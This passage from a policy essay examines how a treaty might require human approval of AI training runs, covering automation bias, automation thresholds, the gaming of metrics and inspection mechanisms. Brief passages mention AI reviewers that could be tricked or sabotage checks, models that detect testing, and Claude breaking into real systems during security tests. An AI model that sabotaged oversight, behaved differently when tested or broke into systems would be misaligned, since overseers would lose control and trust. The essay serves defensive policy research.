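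A more basic difficulty, which Lermen raises, is that automated oversight works only if the overseeing model is reliable and has the goals its makers intended. Producing such a model is one of the unsolved problems that the research is meant to address. Using a different developer's model to write the summaries would reduce the risk that it shares a fault with the model doing the research. People would also have to check the summaries against random samples of the raw material.

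### What people do with machine advice

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation "automation bias," and some of the clearest measurements of it come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

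Experience clearly helped, but specialists who were right four times out of five with good advice were wrong more than half the time with bad advice. They were also doing a familiar task with a known right answer, and reviewers of AI research would often have neither advantage.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review of experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Lermen expects the problem to be worse in AI research, because people stop double-checking after the first few rounds turn out well and research is hard to spot-check.

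It would be difficult to tell from ordinary company data whether reviewers had stopped checking the work carefully. Anthropic's staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026. Better models probably explain most of this, but staff who had stopped looking closely would also make fewer corrections. That could raise the measured success rate too, because another Claude does the scoring and counts a session as a success when the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction.

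The most promising remedies change how reviewers work. Reviewers could write down their own verdict before seeing the machine's, which would at least show how often they later gave way to it. They could also handle fewer requests at a time, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both remedies take reviewing time, which is another reason to give reviewers fewer decisions.

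### Article 14 as a model

The European Union has already tried to write meaningful human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, and not to the research that produces AI. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them

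- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

A companion article, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires organisations using a high-risk system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The two articles cover information, competence and the power to refuse, but they cover time only if "support" includes it. Neither article stops an overseer from profiting from the decision.

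A treaty could borrow this list, but it would have to reverse the default. Under Article 14, the system keeps running unless someone steps in, so a distracted overseer lets everything through. At a human checkpoint, the same distraction delays the work, which stays stopped until someone acts.

One paragraph of Article 14 comes closer to an approval duty. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. A two-person rule for a thousand changes a day would raise the number of reviewers from 42 to 84. For seven decisions a year it would add very little work, and the TASTE results suggest that a second opinion would often differ. The confirmations need to be separate because a second reviewer who sees the first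 signature may treat it as a recommendation to approve.

Article 14 has no track record yet. An annotated edition of *Article 14* gives its starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them.

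The list costs little to use, but an organisation could tick every item without its overseers catching a single error. The item about automation bias is especially weak, given Parasuraman and Manzey's findings about instructions. Watching overseers at work gives real evidence but needs specialists, and the results may not carry over to other tasks or to an updated system. It also takes many trials, because a review team that caught 20 planted faults out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such faults (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the list and adding experiments where its results are unclear. For the handful of laboratories that a treaty on AI research would cover, the experiments seem affordable from the start.

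They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, since an organisation can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. A requirement for "meaningful human approval" alone would have this defect. States would do better to agree on numbers in advance, such as a minimum number of days for reviewing a successor model and a maximum number of decisions per reviewer per week. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but much harder to reinterpret after a dispute had begun.

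### Whether a poor approval is still worth having

Even with all these safeguards, a sceptic could expect reviewers to end up signing whatever arrives. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight required of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An empty approval may therefore do harm by taking the place of a stricter rule.

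The usual reply is that even a slow and imperfect sign-off creates a pause, a record and a person who is liable. The strength of this reply depends on where in the research process the sign-off is required.

A pause has value only if it stops something important. The nine-day review of the imaginary laboratory's scoring method delayed little besides the method itself. Keeping model B out of research until June was a more serious restraint. It gave outsiders time to object, and would have done so even if the reviewers had read nothing. A compulsory waiting period would have given outsiders the same time, so the pause alone is a weak argument for involving a reviewer.

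A better argument for requiring approval is the written record it creates. Laboratories already log what their systems do, but to request approval, people must also write down beforehand what they expect and which risks they have considered. Reviewers can then compare the outcome with the prediction, as they did with B's test results. If something goes wrong years later, investigators will have a dated account of what the developer knew, even if the reviewer only skimmed it.

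People tend to read more carefully when their own name is on the document, so making reviewers liable for what they approve could help. But it could also be unfair to them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. A junior reviewer with 20 seconds per change would be in that position, and the company would have an easy scapegoat. It would be fairer, and probably more effective, to hold liable the executive who decides how many reviewers there are and how much time they get.

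The reply is convincing for a large training run or a successor model, where the wait is long, the written case is substantial and a senior person can answer for the decision. It fails for a thousand code changes a day, where each pause lasts seconds, the record adds almost nothing to the automatic log, and the person who signs has no real chance to refuse. In a treaty, such signatures could be worse than none, because a foreign government might rely on them and relax its other precautions.

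## When the duty would begin and end, and who would decide

Large training runs and successor models are the best places to require human approval, but a treaty must also settle which laboratories need that approval and when the requirement begins. The treaty cannot cover every case of a machine improving a machine. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a chip, also make the code run faster, and programmers routinely use a compiler to build its own next version. Automatic tuning software tries many settings for a model's training and keeps the best. Models also write synthetic data, which are artificial examples used to train other models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that such data is becoming more important to AI research.

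The treaty therefore needs a threshold, a measurable condition that triggers the duty. It must be low enough that the duty begins before people lose control of the research, but high enough that reviewers don't spend their time on routine tools such as compilers.

### Routine development and self-improvement

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has begun a project on this problem with an initial grant of $875,000. When announcing it, the institute pointed out that no agreed signals exist for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The project's first article, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, tries to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations need stronger safeguards.

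It makes sense to look at configurations because the risk depends on what a model can access as well as on how capable it is. A model that suggests code to an engineer poses a different risk from a copy that can start training runs and deploy the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes its subject as systems "capable of self-modification and improvement", which is too broad for a legal test because automatic tuning could meet it.

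Ginns and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which an AI system must devise, make, test and deploy changes to itself or its successor with no person taking part. A compiler doesn't qualify because it only carries out changes that its programmers specified. Tuning software doesn't qualify either, because people choose the range of settings it proposes and tests, and they decide whether to use the result. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, similarly defines recursive self-improvement as full automation with no human intervention.

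These definitions describe the end point well but would make a bad trigger, because a duty to keep people involved would begin only once they had dropped out. A laboratory could also postpone the duty indefinitely by having one employee click a button somewhere in the process, since some human involvement would remain. A useful threshold has to come earlier, while people still do a good part of the work.

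### Two thresholds from Chinese and Western researchers

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an earlier starting point. Its 13 authors work at Western and Chinese institutions, including Redwood Research, Mila in Montreal, Shanghai AI Lab, and Fudan and Tsinghua universities. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants and responds to the Beijing red line, whose criteria for meaningful human approval the authors found unclear.

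A laboratory reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up the agents in software research would cost the laboratory more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, frontier developers should

1. thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and assure themselves that those systems are safe, even as agents take over the work
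2. have robust tools to detect agents that egregiously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs or researching weapons of mass destruction.

Threshold Two concerns speed. Agents reach it when they can improve themselves or other AI systems to catastrophic capabilities under all of these conditions:

- The improvement is rapid, taking a year, for example.
- The resulting capabilities are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
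- The process needs less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training at the time.
- It needs no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills can give.

Before that point, developers should also

3. rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows through AI-accelerated research, including risks from models in internal use only
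4. have security good enough to stop outside attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software, such as a model's weights.

None of the four recommendations requires anyone to stop and wait for approval. The second comes closest, because a developer can't detect an unauthorised training run unless somebody has the job of authorising runs. The paper would mainly help a treaty define when the duty applies, and its authors are cautious even about that. They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and add that the thresholds bind nobody. They meant them as deadlines for having precautions ready, and they estimate that most of those precautions take more than two years to prepare.

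### Whether an inspector could measure them

Threshold One compares two losses that the laboratory has not suffered. A little algebra shows how large the effect of the agents must be. Suppose that agents multiply the laboratory's output by *u*, and that output rises with the number of staff to the power *a*. Without agents the laboratory keeps 1/*u* of its output, and without half its staff it keeps 1/2^*a*. It has therefore reached the threshold when

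*u* > 2^*a*

If halving the staff would halve output (*a* = 1), the agents must at least double output to reach Threshold One. If the remaining staff could drop the less promising projects and keep 71% of output (*a* = 0.5), a gain of about 41% is enough. In both cases, Threshold One is well short of full automation. A true fourfold gain in staff productivity, the figure debated in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, would put Anthropic far beyond the threshold.

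An inspector could estimate *u* by taking agents away from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and comparing their progress with that of other teams. The estimate would be rough. Engineers who have not written code by hand for a year would do badly at first, so a short trial would exaggerate the loss. Staff would also know which result their employer wanted. An inspector could not measure *a* with a similar trial, because no laboratory would lay off half its researchers for one. An inspector could probably tell whether a laboratory was far below or far above the threshold, but not in which month it had crossed.

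Threshold Two is harder still. The direct test would be to let agents try to develop catastrophic capabilities. Nobody should do that, so an inspector would have to forecast instead. The compute limit would also rise with the size of the largest training runs. If those used 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be 10^28. Clymer and colleagues suggest watching the pace of algorithmic progress, how much agents help staff in controlled trials, and scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. But they propose no specific metric, because developers can see when improvement has stopped but not whether slow improvement will continue. Clymer and colleagues also accept that the threshold may never be crossed.

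A human checkpoint that began at Threshold Two would probably begin too late, even if the threshold could be measured perfectly. In the paper's example, agents that had just met the definition could be a year away from catastrophic capabilities, and states would have to spend some of that year arguing about the measurement. Threshold One comes at about the right stage but is too vague to trigger a legal duty.

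### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a voluntary document that lists capabilities calling for stronger precautions. All three frameworks cover AI research. In the versions from early 2025, which the companies can revise without asking anyone, the thresholds were roughly these:

| Framework | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
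| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | The model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Two years of average progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year |
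| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

If AI doubled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would have crossed its second threshold and Google DeepMind probably its first. OpenAI would be less than halfway to its threshold of five times the old speed. A treaty could not adopt all three companies' thresholds, and civil-society groups have called for a common one.

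Agreeing on a number would not be enough, because people convert evidence into speed in different ways. In April 2026 Anthropic considered whether gains in staff productivity had doubled its overall progress, and estimated that doubling would require gains about ten times larger than those it observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, interpreted this as staff working about 40 times faster, and replied that a fivefold speed-up would probably be enough. It read a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project as implying an eightfold speed-up, approximately. The highest estimate of the AI speed-up needed to reach the same threshold is therefore eight times the lowest.

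Another problem is deciding how much of a speedup to attribute to AI. Salvaggio reports METR's uncertain estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose at twice the earlier rate and that AI assistance caused 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would account for a pace 1.8 times the earlier one. Whether that counts as doubling depends on how the commitment is worded.

The consequences of crossing these thresholds were also mostly tighter security and a written safety argument. OpenAI's second threshold came closest to a human checkpoint, because the company committed to halting development until it had specified adequate safeguards, though it would have decided for itself when they were adequate.

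### Three meters of automation, and how to game them

A treaty could use a figure that companies already count, and Anthropic's share of research led by AI seems the obvious candidate. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, this is the share of internal research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision, and it rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026.

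The figure depends on how a company divides its work into projects and on what it counts as supervision. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 equally weighted projects. If managers split each of the other 74 in two, AI leads 26 of 174, or 15%, though nobody's job has changed. If managers hold a weekly meeting about each AI-led project, they can argue that their supervision is no longer merely high-level. At present, a company may be tempted to make the figure look large. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and a high degree of automation is attractive to investors. If the figure triggered a legal duty, the company would have a reason to make it look small.

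AI's share of the work can mislead even when nobody cheats. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that any "fraction of work done by AIs" doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If agents run thousands of marginal experiments that no person would have bothered with, AI's share rises although people still lead everything important. Similarly, a reader in another discussion on the blog quotes the argument that AI could write 90% of a company's code but less than double its engineers' productivity, because it makes low-value code so easy to produce.

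OpenAI's measure is agent workdays per researcher, which rose elevenfold over five months of 2026, according to Ginns and colleagues. A company could lower this ratio by giving more of its staff the title of researcher or by moving agents to another department's budget. If a workday means the time an agent spends running, faster agents would also lower the ratio while doing the same work. If a workday means the amount of work a person could do in a day, someone has to estimate that amount for each task. The elevenfold rise is also hard to interpret without the starting level, since it could be a rise from 0.1 workdays to 1.1 or from 10 to 110.

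Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This measure would be the easiest of the three to game, because a one-word comment from an engineer could count as a contribution and a two-line repair counts as much as a new training method. The other 12% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because Google DeepMind's figure covers only code changes, while Anthropic's covers all research and development.

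A human checkpoint would also distort these measures. If the law required a signature on every code change, the share with human involvement would immediately rise to 100%, however little review went into each signature. A measure used to trigger the duty might then appear to show that the duty was no longer needed. Anthropic expects its published numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow down.

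Rapid change also makes a threshold hard to monitor. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which means the odds roughly doubled each month. If that trend continued, the share would pass 50% about six weeks after the August measurement and 90% about three months later. This forecast rests on only two measurements, and growth may well have slowed, but if inspectors checked the threshold only once a year, their findings could be badly out of date before the next check.

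Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics because none is reliable alone and they can make up for one another's weaknesses. These include how researchers spend their time, how compute is distributed, and how spending is split between machines and people. The metric most relevant to human checkpoints is the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. An auditor could take the last ten decisions to change a training method or start a large run, and find out who proposed each one, who wrote the supporting case, and whether anyone seriously considered an alternative. Chan and colleagues would worry most if AI's part in such decisions rose while staff were also finding more defects in its work. The company could still stage the decisions, but it would have to fake ten paper trails and coach everyone involved, which is harder than redefining a percentage.

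States could avoid much of the measurement problem by requiring approvals from the day the treaty took effect, for every developer with more than an agreed amount of compute. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can measure automation, and three approvals in five months would be a light burden for a large laboratory. Some laboratories would have to seek approval before their research was automated enough to need it, but that seems a small drawback compared with having to prove when it became so. States could then use measurements of automation to decide when a laboratory needed closer supervision, such as separate approval of changes to its tests. A wrong measurement would still do some harm, but human approval would be required either way.

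### How the duty would end

Most proposals to limit AI are vague about when the limits would end. Scher and colleagues want restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

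Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how states might choose such conditions. Finke first looked at earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specified conditions for bringing the whole treaty to an end. They mostly dealt with a state that wanted to leave before the goal had been reached. Finke then graded seven options for an AI agreement by how well they track the real risk, how easily states could verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether they have worked before. These are the first three grades:

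| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limits have no planned end | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed period | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
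| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

Only the fixed period also scored high on precedent. Its weakness is that the end date is known in advance, so developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last year preparing for a burst of activity. An absence of incidents is only partly reassuring, because safe operation under limits does not show that development without them would be safe. Anyone who wanted the limits to continue could also stage an incident.

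Finke recommends a combination, in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI that escapes control. The organisation would propose the conditions, but the member states would have to agree to them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a state could withdraw with four months' notice.

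The five years and the new organisation would suit human checkpoints well. But Finke was writing about a cap on training compute among NATO's members and China, and two details fit a duty to obtain human approval less well.

The first is the notice period. Finke based it on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, about four months, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. But a laboratory leaving a system of human checkpoints would already have its data centres, so it could use the four months to prepare everything short of the forbidden steps and start its next training run the day the notice expired. AI's share of Anthropic's research rose from 1% to 26% in about four months. The other members would want a longer period, perhaps the 12 months in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although a state that badly wants to leave may not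 wait.

States may also disagree about whether to extend the duty. An extension needs every member's agreement, so any one government can let the duty lapse by refusing. That is defensible for a compute cap, which burdens its members more the longer it lasts. A few approvals a year are a much lighter burden, and it would be safer to continue them until members agreed to stop.

Human checkpoints could also produce some of the evidence for relaxing them. If the predictions in a developer's requests for approval had proved accurate for several generations, and its AI reviewers had caught planted faults as reliably as its human reviewers, states could reasonably let it combine two approvals into one. Developers would respond with vague predictions, so the reviewers would have to require numerical ones.

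### Who would rule on a threshold

The company knows most about its own research and has most to lose from an unwelcome ruling. A recent case shows how far an outside reviewer can correct for this. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A treaty would require a definite finding on whether the threshold had been crossed.

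The review also shows the limits of inspection by invitation, because Anthropic could remove non-public information before METR published. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. A Chinese official reading the published version would have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and has promised them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would help establish the facts, but it would not give the evaluators authority to declare that a duty had begun.

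A government can have that authority, and it can compel a company to hand over data. GovAI, in a paper whose many authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, calls for embedded auditors and compulsory reports on the extent of automation, the pace of progress and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. This arrangement seems right for domestic law, but it would work less well between rival countries, because a government that sees its leading laboratory as a national asset has a strong incentive to find that the threshold is still some way off. Publishing only industry totals would make this worse by hiding a single laboratory that had crossed the threshold.

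An international body would be more credible to the other side, provided it could see the evidence, but states may not accept its rulings. Finke considers a council of experts that would decide when to relax the limits, but expects governments to resist it because they might weigh the risks differently. Finke therefore recommends that the new organisation propose and the states decide. That works for ending a duty, but it would give the state whose laboratory had crossed the threshold a veto over starting one.

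The rules for starting and ending closer supervision could therefore differ. A finding by any one of the company, its government or the international body could be enough to start it, while all the member states would have to agree to end it. A rival could abuse this by pressing the international body for a finding just to slow a competitor down. To make that less attractive, the finding could lapse after, say, 90 days unless the body's inspectors confirmed it from the laboratory's own records. The added supervision could also cover only a few more decisions, so that a false alarm would delay the laboratory by weeks rather than by a generation of models. If the laboratory's government refused to open the records, the supervision would stay in place, which would give the government a reason to let the inspectors in.

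## Checking laboratories that have declared their work

Under a human checkpoint rule, the legality of a training run depends on whether the right person approved it first. An inspector who finds the run in a laboratory's records therefore cannot yet tell whether the rule was broken, whereas under a ban finding it would be enough. The laboratory has to show that each required approval came before the work, that a qualified person gave it, and that no work bypassed a checkpoint.

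Dated documents can support the claims about timing and the signer, but no document can prove that nobody bypassed the approval. This last claim resembles a ban, which requires proof only that something did not happen. A human checkpoint rule therefore gives inspectors more to check than a ban on the same work. It also spares them the difficult judgement of whether a piece of research was dangerous or new, because any work of a listed kind that started without a signature is a breach.

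Few promises about AI safety are as easy to test as a commitment to human checkpoints. An inspector can test the claim that a named reviewer approved a particular run at 16:40 on 18 March. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies' present claims about the risk of losing control of AI, by contrast, are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence.

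### Scher's catalogue

These checks apply to declared laboratories, meaning organisations that have told inspectors of their AI research and accepted monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 possible mechanisms, 12 of which are for declared laboratories. Another eight would help to find or deter covert projects, meaning AI research hidden from inspectors in breach of an agreement. Five concern what chips are doing, and three would stop dangerous models and know-how from spreading. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty with the 10^24 FLOP ceiling.

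Scher wrote the catalogue for a treaty that bans some research outright. The table adapts the parts that would be most useful for human checkpoints.

| Mechanism | Use under a human checkpoint rule | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered research plans | The request for approval doubles as the plan, so inspectors know what the laboratory intended | Yes; clinical trials already work this way |
| Record requests | Inspectors choose a decision and ask for its file, code changes and chip use | Yes; chemical weapons inspectors have similar rights |
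| Signed ledger | Fixes the date of each approval, so nobody can backdate one | Mostly; the two sides must agree on who keeps it |
| Attestations by several employees | Staff from different divisions swear that no listed work began unapproved | Yes, but weak |
| Resident auditors | They watch reviews take place and may notice work that nobody listed | Yes, if the state lets them in |
| AI-assisted code review | Compares each job with the approved file | Tools exist, but not ones that rival states both trust |
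| Tests for unexplained capability gains | Flag a model that has improved more than its approved changes suggest | Only as a reason to ask questions |

Scher ranks AI-assisted code review first in this group and record requests near the bottom, because records provide weaker evidence than an on-site auditor. Records should rank higher for human checkpoints, because the approval is itself a record and most of an inspector's questions will start from it.

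Registration also makes forbidden work harder to excuse. Scher argues that once a laboratory has to register its plans, forbidden work means either that the authorities misjudged a plan or that someone deliberately hid it from them. Under a ban, registration is less reliable because it is hard to predict where research will lead. That matters less when inspectors only have to check whether the laboratory did what it said it would do.

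The ledger is meant to stop a laboratory from starting a run first and getting the signature later. The laboratory computes a fingerprint for each document and each version of its code. A fingerprint is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. The laboratory sends the fingerprints to the inspectors as it works, and the inspectors learn nothing about a file's contents until they ask for it. They then recompute its fingerprint to confirm that this exact file existed on the stated date. This check can't show whether a document is honest, and it can't detect work that nobody entered in the ledger.

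Attestations are the cheapest mechanism. Scher suggests at least five signatories and cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which American chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's accounts every quarter and face criminal penalties for lying. Scher expects attestations to fail against a highly competent cheat, who could presumably find five people willing to lie. They would still make it harder for one impatient manager to skip an approval, because colleagues who might have ignored the omission would have to sign a false statement themselves.

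The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor in an AI laboratory could sit in on a review and see whether anyone asked a hard question, which is difficult to tell from written records.

AI-assisted code review would be easier here than under a ban, because it would mostly compare the job about to start with the approved file instead of having to recognise a new training algorithm. Scher's worries about it still apply. Inspectors would have to confirm that the review happens every time, that it covers the right code, and that nobody has tricked the reviewing model. The model could also sabotage the check.

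Capability tests are the weakest of the seven. An unexplained gain could have an innocent cause, such as the extra chips that improved the imaginary model A. Scher adds that researchers cannot yet predict well how a change in development will affect a model's abilities, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A surprising score would justify a visit but would not by itself prove a violation.

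Several of the other mechanisms would do little for human checkpoints. Reviewing papers before publication controls what researchers tell others, and monitoring chip factories helps only if a treaty restricts chip design.

### One inspection

Suppose an inspector visits the imaginary developer in July and picks the main training run from March. The approval file names two reviewers and is timestamped 16:40 on 18 March. It contains the training code, a description of the data, the compute estimate and the list of small repairs that A may make without asking. The file's fingerprint matches the one the laboratory sent out that evening, so nobody wrote or edited the file afterwards.

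The inspector then needs to know when the run began. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, recorded a start at 06:05 on 19 March. The laboratory controls the scheduler's clock, so the inspector also checks the electricity company's meter readings, which show that demand jumped that morning. The approval came about 13 hours before the run.

The same log shows that the run failed in the third week and restarted at 02:10 on 7 April, after a repair that was not on the list. Someone restarted it without waiting for the reviewer, who signed for the repair 35 minutes later, at 02:45. This is a breach, but a minor one unless the inspector finds others like it.

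The inspector then interviews one of the reviewers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff, and Scher suggests that the researcher's own country could oversee such interviews to guard against misconduct. The inspector asks which result in the file was most worrying and what would have led to a refusal. The reviewer answers both questions well, without help, but has never heard of a dataset that appears in the run's logs when the inspector mentions it.

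The inspector then checks the code that was actually run. Its fingerprint at launch matches the approved version, but the settings file, which nobody had thought to fingerprint, specifies a different dataset from the one approved. The signatures on the March approval were real and early enough, and the reviewers were competent, but they had approved a different run. Whether or not the developer made an honest mistake, a treaty would have to make laboratories fingerprint settings and data as well as code.

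A laboratory could run one program and show the inspector another. To detect this, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss re-running part of the declared work. The inspector might choose an hour of the March run at random and ask for the model's weights at the start and end of it, along with the code, settings and data. If repeating that hour from the same starting weights gives final weights that differ by clearly more than small rounding differences, the laboratory ran something else. The repeat has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

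### Random samples and missing records

The imaginary developer needed only three approvals in five months, so an inspector could check every one. If a treaty also covered experiments above a compute limit, there might be thousands, and inspectors would have to sample. If a fraction *f* of the approvals are false and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false approval is

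1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of approvals are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance is almost the same whether there are 10,000 approvals in total or 100,000. But the calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every false approval in the sample. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the chance falls to 78%, and getting back to 95% takes about 600 checks.

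The formula is no use if the laboratory chooses what goes into the log. The laboratory can leave out the work that nobody approved, so that every approval in the log is genuine. Then *f* is zero, and the inspector has no chance of finding a violation, however many approvals they check.

Records can also be incomplete without dishonesty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR, it found more that the scan had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which no sample of the original 141,000 could have revealed.

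Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding any other case as serious. This suggests that automated searches are more promising than random samples for finding rare incidents. If each of the four incidents filled one transcript, a random sample of 300 from the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 400,000 chance of including any of them.

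A laboratory might need only one unapproved training run to evade the rule. To find that run, inspectors would have to search everything and compare the laboratory's log with an independent count of its work. Chip-hours are the most promising count, because if declared jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, few are left for undeclared jobs.

### What outsiders can see today

The closest existing equivalent to a treaty inspector is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to its staff's. Such access is new. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) found that outside evaluators often had limited access, information and time. They also usually saw only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external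 testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, when a company uses a model internally. Companies also approve training methods and training runs at that earlier stage.

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed a letter setting out how embedded evaluation should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five conditions:

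- Evaluators are independent of the company, control what they write, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
- Each company takes in several evaluation organisations and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to narrow redactions with a time limit, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies cannot retaliate against them, for instance through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
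- They get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

A treaty could copy most of this list, but it would have to add the authority to declare a breach or stop work.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report predates this kind of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because the safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out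 of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So a foreign government that relied on the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. The figures on research speed showed a similar gap. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. That difference could determine whether Anthropic's own threshold of a doubling had been met.

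Outsiders with more detailed information can also catch plain mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", which nobody could have spotted from the summary alone.

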